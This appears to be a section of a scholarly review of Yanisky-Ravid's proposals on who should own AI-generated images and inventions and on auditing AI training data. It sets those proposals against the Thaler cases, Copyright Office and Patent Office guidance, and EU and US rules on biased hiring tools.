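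The court did not decide whether Thaler could himself be the author because he had made and used the machine, an argument he had already given up. Nor did it decide how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. It also said it didn't need to decide whether the Constitution itself requires human authors, as the Copyright Office had argued. This last question matters most for Yanisky-Ravid, because if the Office is right, Congress could not use its copyright power to adopt her model.

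On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Its refusal is not a ruling on the merits. The Court takes a case only if at least four of the nine justices vote to hear it, and it rejects nearly all requests, usually without giving reasons. The D.C. Circuit's decision stands and binds the federal trial court in Washington, but another appeals court could disagree, and the Supreme Court could take up the question in a later case.

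### The briefs for Thaler

Yanisky-Ravid led two amicus briefs supporting Thaler. In *Brief of Legal Professors*, filed in the D.C. Circuit on 26 January 2024, Yanisky-Ravid, Chen and colleagues proposed that copyright in computer-generated works should go to whoever did the "lion's share" of the work. They took the phrase from *Rearden v. Walt Disney* (2018), a dispute over motion-capture software used in *Beauty and the Beast*. They argued that Thaler had contributed most by designing and developing the Creativity Machine. They compared choosing training data and settings to Napoleon Sarony's work on his 1882 photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Supreme Court upheld Sarony's copyright because he had arranged the scene, costume and light.

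This is hard to reconcile with the earlier *Generating Rembrandt*, which argues that the people who program and train an AI system are too remote from its paintings to own them. It compares them to a piano maker, while the brief compares Thaler to a photographer. The piano maker seems the better comparison for an autonomous work, because Sarony arranged the particular scene in his photograph, while a developer's settings affect every picture the system makes.

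In *Brief of Amici Curiae*, Yanisky-Ravid, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard Law School and colleagues asked the Supreme Court on 31 October 2025 to take the case. Section IX of the brief presents work made for hire as a practical answer "already codified into law". But in 2017, Yanisky-Ravid wrote that the doctrine was too narrow and that Congress would have to extend it. The brief would also give ownership to "end-users or owners" of AI systems, without saying who prevails when they are different people.

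In the same section, Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues attack the Copyright Office for asking whether a person controlled and could predict the expressive parts of a work. They argue that copyright has never required predictability, since it protects improvised jazz and wildlife photography. They are right that artists should not lose copyright just because the result surprised them. But the jazz musician plays the notes and the photographer frames the animal, whereas nobody makes the equivalent choice in an autonomous work. They reply that Thaler did make it, by training the system and choosing the result. If so, he was the author in the ordinary way and did not need the work-made-for-hire doctrine. Their argument is also hard to reconcile with the 2017 article, where unpredictability was a main reason for denying programmers the copyright.

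Section X offers a further alternative, that the AI can itself be an author if it does the lion's share of the work. The brief cites *Rearden* again, but the question there was whether copyright in a program might extend to the program's output. If it did, the software's owner, usually the developer, would benefit, but the software would not become an author. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, so the inconsistency is not improper. Still, the two sections together would allow the picture to belong to the system's user, its owner, its developer or the machine itself, and the 2017 article had rejected the last two.

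The brief differs most from Yanisky-Ravid's 2017 position on what is at stake. It opens by claiming that excluding AI-generated works "threatens the foundations of American creativity, innovation, and economic growth", whereas in 2017 she expected exclusion to change little. AI use has grown enormously since then, which could justify a change of mind. The brief cites a McKinsey survey in which 78% of respondents' organisations used AI in at least one business function. But that growth happened while the Copyright Office was refusing to protect purely AI-generated material, which suggests that people will use these systems without copyright in the output. None of the brief's figures measures what difference copyright would make.

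Some of its other claims are mistaken. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues write that there appears to be no US case of copyright protection for a work made with AI, even where a person contributed substantially. But the Office had recognised Kristina Kashtanova as the author of the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, and of its selection and arrangement of words and pictures, as *Prompting the E-Brushes* (2024) recounts. It refused only the individual images, which the image generator Midjourney produced. Yanisky-Ravid and colleagues also accuse the D.C. Circuit of deferring to the Office's reading of the statute, although the Supreme Court had told courts in *Loper Bright* (2024) to stop deferring in this way. Millett cited *Loper Bright* and said the court was using its own judgment, although she did give weight to the Office's long-standing practice.

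The government's fullest reply to such arguments is the Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The Office received more than 10,000 comments for its AI study, about half of which addressed whether AI output can be copyrighted. The vast majority of those agreed that existing law was adequate and that purely AI-generated material should stay unprotected. Some commenters feared that a large volume of AI output would weaken the incentives for humans to create. The Office considered the effects on incentives, artists with disabilities and foreign competition, and recommended no change in the law. It stressed that people can use AI as an aid without losing copyright, which answers much of the concern about artists with disabilities.

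Millett answered that Thaler had not explained how the rule would lead to fewer original works, since machines don't respond to economic incentives. Yanisky-Ravid had made the same point eight years earlier.

Scholars have also raised objections. Catanzaro observes that the incentive theory assumes a human creator with intentions and experiences, so its implications for a system with neither are unclear. *ARTificial* (2024) argues that copyright is the wrong tool for AI-generated content. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) is more favourable to her choice of owner. It gives reasons for preferring the user to the developer, including the creativity in the prompt and business practices that may influence courts, but finds that the output may still involve too little human authorship for anyone to own it.

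### What a user can own now

In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output, at least with the technology then generally available. A person can still own any of their own expression that remains in the output, their creative changes to the output, and their creative arrangement of AI-generated material. The Office decides case by case. Yanisky-Ravid had suggested a more generous standard in 2017. She thought that pressing a button on a random music generator would not earn copyright, but that choosing the instruments, key, tempo or style might.

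*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in the federal court in Colorado, concerns a question the court did not decide in *Thaler*, which is whether a person who prompts an AI can be the author of the result. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with Midjourney, and says that it expresses his own conception. The Copyright Office refused to register it, and he sued in September 2024. The case was still pending in October 2025, when the Supreme Court brief discussed it. It is a better test of the question than *Thaler* because Allen claims to be the author himself. A win for him would help users who work hard on their prompts, but would not protect works made autonomously.

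Chinese courts have been more willing than American ones to treat a user as an author. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li had copyright in an AI-generated image because the choice of prompts and settings showed "a certain degree of intellectual investment". A court in Changshu reached a similar result in March 2025, though another Chinese court has since ruled against a user who had shown too little creative input. The D.C. Circuit brief cites *Li* as part of a global trend towards "copyrighting autonomous works", but Chinese law, like American law, requires a human author.

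If nobody owns an autonomous work, anyone may copy it, and an injured person cannot find a defendant by looking for the copyright owner. The lack of an owner to sue matters less than Yanisky-Ravid's model implies, because whoever publishes an infringing picture is liable even without owning it, as the bakery would be.

The greater risk is that a user accused of generating an infringing image will use the Copyright Office's reasoning as a defence. Goodyear points out in *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the Office has refused registrations on the ground that the AI system, rather than the developer or the user, creates the specific expression. This defence would be harder for someone who, like Allen, had told the Office that the image was the product of 600 careful prompts. No one makes such a claim about autonomous works, so courts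 would need a rule of liability for them that does not depend on authorship.

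## Inventions without patents and checks on training data

Yanisky-Ravid has made two proposals that don't depend on anyone owning a copyright. In 2018 she and Xiaoqiong (Jackie) Liu argued that nobody should be able to patent an invention made by an AI system. In 2019 she and Sean Hallisey proposed that auditors should inspect the data firms use to train AI systems.

### Inventions nobody may patent

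A patent gives its owner up to twenty years during which nobody else may make, use or sell the invention without permission. In return, the applicant must publish how the invention works. The usual justification for patents, according to *Artificial Inventorship*, is that too few people would invent if they could not recoup their costs. The invention must be new and non-obvious. Oppenheimer (2025) describes non-obviousness as the harder requirement. An invention fails it if putting existing elements together in that way would have been an obvious step for a person of ordinary skill in the field.

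US law also makes applicants name the inventor. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu think this leads officials to look for a human inventor who doesn't exist. Much of their case comes from *Generating Rembrandt*. They use a shorter version of its list of AI features to conclude that a system can independently produce something that would be patentable if a person had made it. They repeat the multi-player argument and argue that theories based on an inventor's personality or on incentives don't fit a machine. They think anyone still looking for a "real" human inventor has misunderstood the technology.

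They would replace patents with licence agreements, electronic controls on access to the invention, and the head start from being first to market. They believe these can encourage innovation and public disclosure.

That seems too optimistic. DABUS, the AI system that Stephen Thaler credits with two inventions, designed a food container with fractal walls. Anyone who buys such a container can measure it and make another. An electronic lock can't prevent this, the head start lasts only until a rival makes a mould, and a licence binds only those who agree to it. The substitutes work better for an invention that stays on a firm's own servers, such as a method for planning delivery routes. But they protect it by keeping it secret, so the public learns less than it would from a patent.

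Drugs are a harder case still, since a competent chemist can often work out what is in a pill. Wasserman, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2024), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, doubt that people need patents as an incentive to create inventions with AI, but see a stronger case for patents as an incentive to bring those inventions to market. De Rassenfosse (2026), in *Patents after the Invention Machine*, adds that patents on ideas that cost little to produce risk becoming windfalls, while drug and biotechnology companies still face high costs between the idea and the product. This is probably the best reply to the 2018 article, though it is weakened a little by the fact that US regulators protect new drugs from generic competitors for some years regardless of patents.

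Other scholars would keep patents for AI inventions but raise the non-obviousness standard, for example by assuming that the person of ordinary skill also has AI tools. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu prefer to exclude these inventions altogether, which they consider a better way to control what gets patented. Some AI inventions would still meet a higher standard, and someone would still have to name an inventor. A higher standard could also deny patents to people who had used no AI. Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, asks whether a skilled person with generative AI would find every invention obvious, which would leave nothing to patent.

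Unlike a higher standard for obviousness, excluding AI inventions from patents requires the patent office to know which inventions came from AI. An examiner can judge obviousness from the invention and what came before it, but has to rely on the applicant to say who or what had the idea. Yanisky-Ravid raised this problem on a 2021 conference panel, saying that some inventors give false details because their firms don't want to admit that they just used AI (transcript in Shapiro, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2021, *7C Competition & Four Concurrent Sessions. Artificial Intelligence*).

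### Why pictures get an owner and inventions don't

Yanisky-Ravid argued in 2017 that users should hold the copyright in AI-made pictures, but in 2018 she argued from nearly the same premises about AI that nobody should hold patents on AI-made inventions. The best justification for the difference is that a patent is a much stronger right. Copyright only stops copying, but a patent also stops a rival who had the same idea independently. A firm that ran an AI system day and night and patented the results could shut rivals out of a whole field of engineering, whereas copyright in a million pictures would restrict them very little.

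US patent law also has no equivalent of copyright's work-made-for-hire rule that Yanisky-Ravid could have extended, since an employee remains the inventor and must transfer the rights to the employer. This explains why she treats patents and copyright differently, but it does less to justify the difference, because she was willing to ask Congress for new copyright law.

Incentives support the opposite arrangement. The user of an image generator can sell a picture the same afternoon, while a company with an AI-designed drug faces years of trials before it can sell the drug. If only one of them gets an exclusive right, it should be the drug company.

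Accountability is also hard to reconcile with the 2018 proposal. In 2017 Yanisky-Ravid argued that ownership gives someone a reason to control what a machine produces. That control can matter more for inventions, because a badly designed machine part can do more damage than a portrait. Sun (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Inventions*, would tie patent rights in AI inventions to legal responsibilities, which is closer to her 2017 argument than her own patent article is. However, a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous product whether or not anyone has patented it, so leaving inventions unowned may leave victims little worse off.

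*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* argues for functional equivalence in copyright, patent and tort law. When nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, the law would treat the two as equivalent in allocating rights and responsibility. Even without accepting that approach, one could argue that the extra strength of patents justifies a shorter term or a stricter test for AI inventions, rather than no patents at all.

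### A separate track for AI

Yanisky-Ravid and Jin wrote *Summoning a New Artificial Intelligence Patent Model* (2020) early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when firms were using AI to look for drugs and vaccines. They proposed a separate patent track for AI systems and the inventions those systems make. Examiners would use AI tools to decide applications faster, and the patents would expire sooner than ordinary ones. Because a trained model can be hard to explain in words, applicants would deposit a working copy, much as they already do with microorganisms. The test of obviousness would assume "a skilled person using an ordinary AI tool in the art".

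Yanisky-Ravid and Jin's plan reverses the 2018 article by allowing the patents and revising the non-obviousness standard. They contrast it with publications that favour "complete abandonment of AI related patents", a fair description of what Yanisky-Ravid had proposed with Liu. The plan treats the many contributors to an AI system as investors whom patents should encourage, whereas previously their number was a reason to stop looking for an inventor. The pandemic made the need for investment in drugs more obvious, but that need already existed in 2018.

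When Yanisky-Ravid raised the idea with Heli Pihlajamaa of the European Patent Office on the 2021 panel, Pihlajamaa thought the existing rules were adequate. Patent offices expect a skilled chemist to know how to use a centrifuge, even if the chemist can't always tell what happens inside it, and they can expect the same with basic AI tools. On deposits, Pihlajamaa said applicants can describe in words what kind of training data they used and why. A deposited model might make it harder for competitors and the public to learn from the patent.

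Burk (2021), replying to a group of articles that includes Yanisky-Ravid's with Liu, similarly argues that US patent law is "entirely capable of accommodating AI innovation" through the discretion that courts and the Patent Office already have. In *Clarifying Assumptions About Artificial Intelligence Before Revolutionising Patent Law*, Kim, Alber and colleagues question whether AI systems invent autonomously, and describe people and computers solving technical problems together. Their objection is somewhat weaker now that AI agents can carry out long research tasks by themselves. Burk's and Pihlajamaa's replies are more convincing on obviousness, where the standard has always changed with the tools of the field, than on inventorship, where US courts have left themselves little discretion.

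### Who counts as an inventor now

Thaler applied for US patents on the food container and a flashing emergency light, naming DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled against him. The question was easier than in his copyright case because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", a word that ordinarily means a human being. The court did not decide whether inventions people make with AI's help can be patented. Daily Journal's *America's original patent system in the AI age* notes that the Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

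The Patent Office has changed its answer to that question. Under its February 2024 guidance, it used a test for human co-inventors to decide whether each named person had contributed significantly to the invention. The Office has since rescinded and replaced that guidance, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Sterne Kessler's *AI Is Inventing Molecules* explains that the new version, from November 2025, treats AI as a sophisticated laboratory tool. A tool can't be a co-inventor, so the test for co-inventors no longer applies when one person works with an AI system. Instead, the person must have conceived the invention, which means having formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention.

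Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that will block a certain protein, and the system returns one that works. The chemist had the goal, but it is doubtful whether they thought of the molecule. The lawyers at Sterne Kessler warn that patents on such inventions may be invalid from the day the Office issues them, and want to let owners apply without naming an inventor. Abbott (2023), who represented Thaler, asked a Senate committee for a broader change, so that how someone discovered an invention would not affect whether they could patent it.

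US law now produces nearly the same result as the 2018 proposal, since an invention that no human conceived can't get a valid patent. But it still depends on identifying a human inventor, an approach Yanisky-Ravid and Liu wanted to abandon, and it gives firms a strong reason to find a human to name.

### Auditing the data instead of the code

In *Equality and Privacy by Design*, Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey address harm that begins before a system produces anything. A system trained on past decisions may learn the prejudice in them. A system may also work badly for groups with few people in its training data. The data may also contain personal information that people never agreed to share.

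They would have regulators examine the data rather than the code and its programmers. This makes sense for neural networks, whose behaviour comes mostly from training. The code for a hiring tool may not mention sex or race, and the same code trained on two companies' records will produce two different tools. An auditor would learn little about either tool from the code, but could use the records to count how many women are in them, see who was hired and ask where the information came from.

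The proposal combines audits, certificates and a safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet set conditions from liability. A government body would run the audits and certification, or private institutions would if no such body existed. A firm whose data passed could advertise the certificate to customers. The safe harbour would give firms a reason to follow the transparency recommendations and open up data they would rather keep secret.

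The later article places responsibility on the firms that build and train AI systems, which Yanisky-Ravid's 2017 model had largely excused. The two positions are compatible if the user compensates the victim and the developer has a separate duty to prevent the harm. Still, the later article recognises that a developer can do a good deal about a system's behaviour without being able to predict each output, a point the earlier one played down.

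### A certified hiring tool

In a hypothetical case, a software firm trains a tool to rank job applicants, using 20,000 old applications to engineering companies and a record of who got the job. The auditor finds that 15% of the applicants were women, and that the companies hired them at half the rate of equally qualified men. A third of the CVs came from a website whose users had not agreed to this use. The firm removes those CVs, adds records from companies with fairer hiring, gets its certificate, and then sells the tool to a hospital.

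The audit has found a privacy violation that tests of the finished tool would be unlikely to reveal. It might also have caught the problem at Amazon, which abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after the tool learned from mostly male CVs to mark down those containing the word "women's".

A check on the training data can't establish how the tool will treat the hospital's applicants. The tool may have learned to use a career break as a stand-in for sex, and the hospital may set a cut-off score that excludes far more women than men. Nurses also differ from engineers, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI* calls this kind of mismatch deployment bias. Its example is a tool trained on urban data that fails often in rural areas. It also warns of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later training.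 The hospital's tool could develop one if the firm retrained it on the people the tool had recommended.

For these reasons, Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, want professional auditors, under government oversight, to carry out mandatory audits of the data, the model and its deployment. The most useful test for the hospital would be to run the finished tool on real applications and compare how often it selects each group. New York City already requires an annual audit of this kind for many automated hiring tools. An audit of the data can explain why a tool is biased, but it is a poor way to detect the bias.

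Testing outcomes creates a conflict between equality and privacy, the two aims in Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey's title. To find out whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group, an auditor needs to know which applicants belong to it. *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability* argues that applicants must therefore disclose private information and let others keep it, or the tools may keep learning in ways that worsen the bias. An independent auditor who held the sensitive records separately from the employer could reduce the loss of privacy.

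The safe harbour is the riskiest part of the plan. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects a well-qualified nurse returning from a career break. Under US law, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes women without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. The developer may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 allowed a job applicant to pursue a claim that the software company Workday had acted as the employers' agent. If a certificate blocked such claims, the nurse could sue only the hospital, which would point out that it had bought a certified tool. If the certificate protected the hospital too, the nurse would get no compensation.

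A narrower safe harbour could avoid most of this. It could protect certified firms from government fines but not from victims' claims, or count the certificate as evidence of care that a victim may rebut. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, took the second approach by presuming that firms that complied had used reasonable care. Either would be better than immunity, especially if audited firms chose and paid their own auditors, who would then have a reason to be lenient.

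### What the law requires of developers

Current laws contain only parts of this proposal. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. Both laws rely on the developer's own description and don't require an independent auditor to certify the data. A tool that only ranks applicants would probably fall outside both laws.

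From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such state law. Like the related California and New York laws, it mainly addresses severe risks from the most powerful models, so it would not normally apply to a small firm selling hiring software.

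Another part of the EU's Act, on high-risk systems, comes closest to the hiring example because it covers tools for selecting job applicants. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for likely bias and take steps to correct it. They may use sensitive information such as ethnicity to do so, under strict safeguards. But the makers of hiring tools generally assess their own compliance, whereas Yanisky-Ravid and Hallisey wanted someone else to examine the data.
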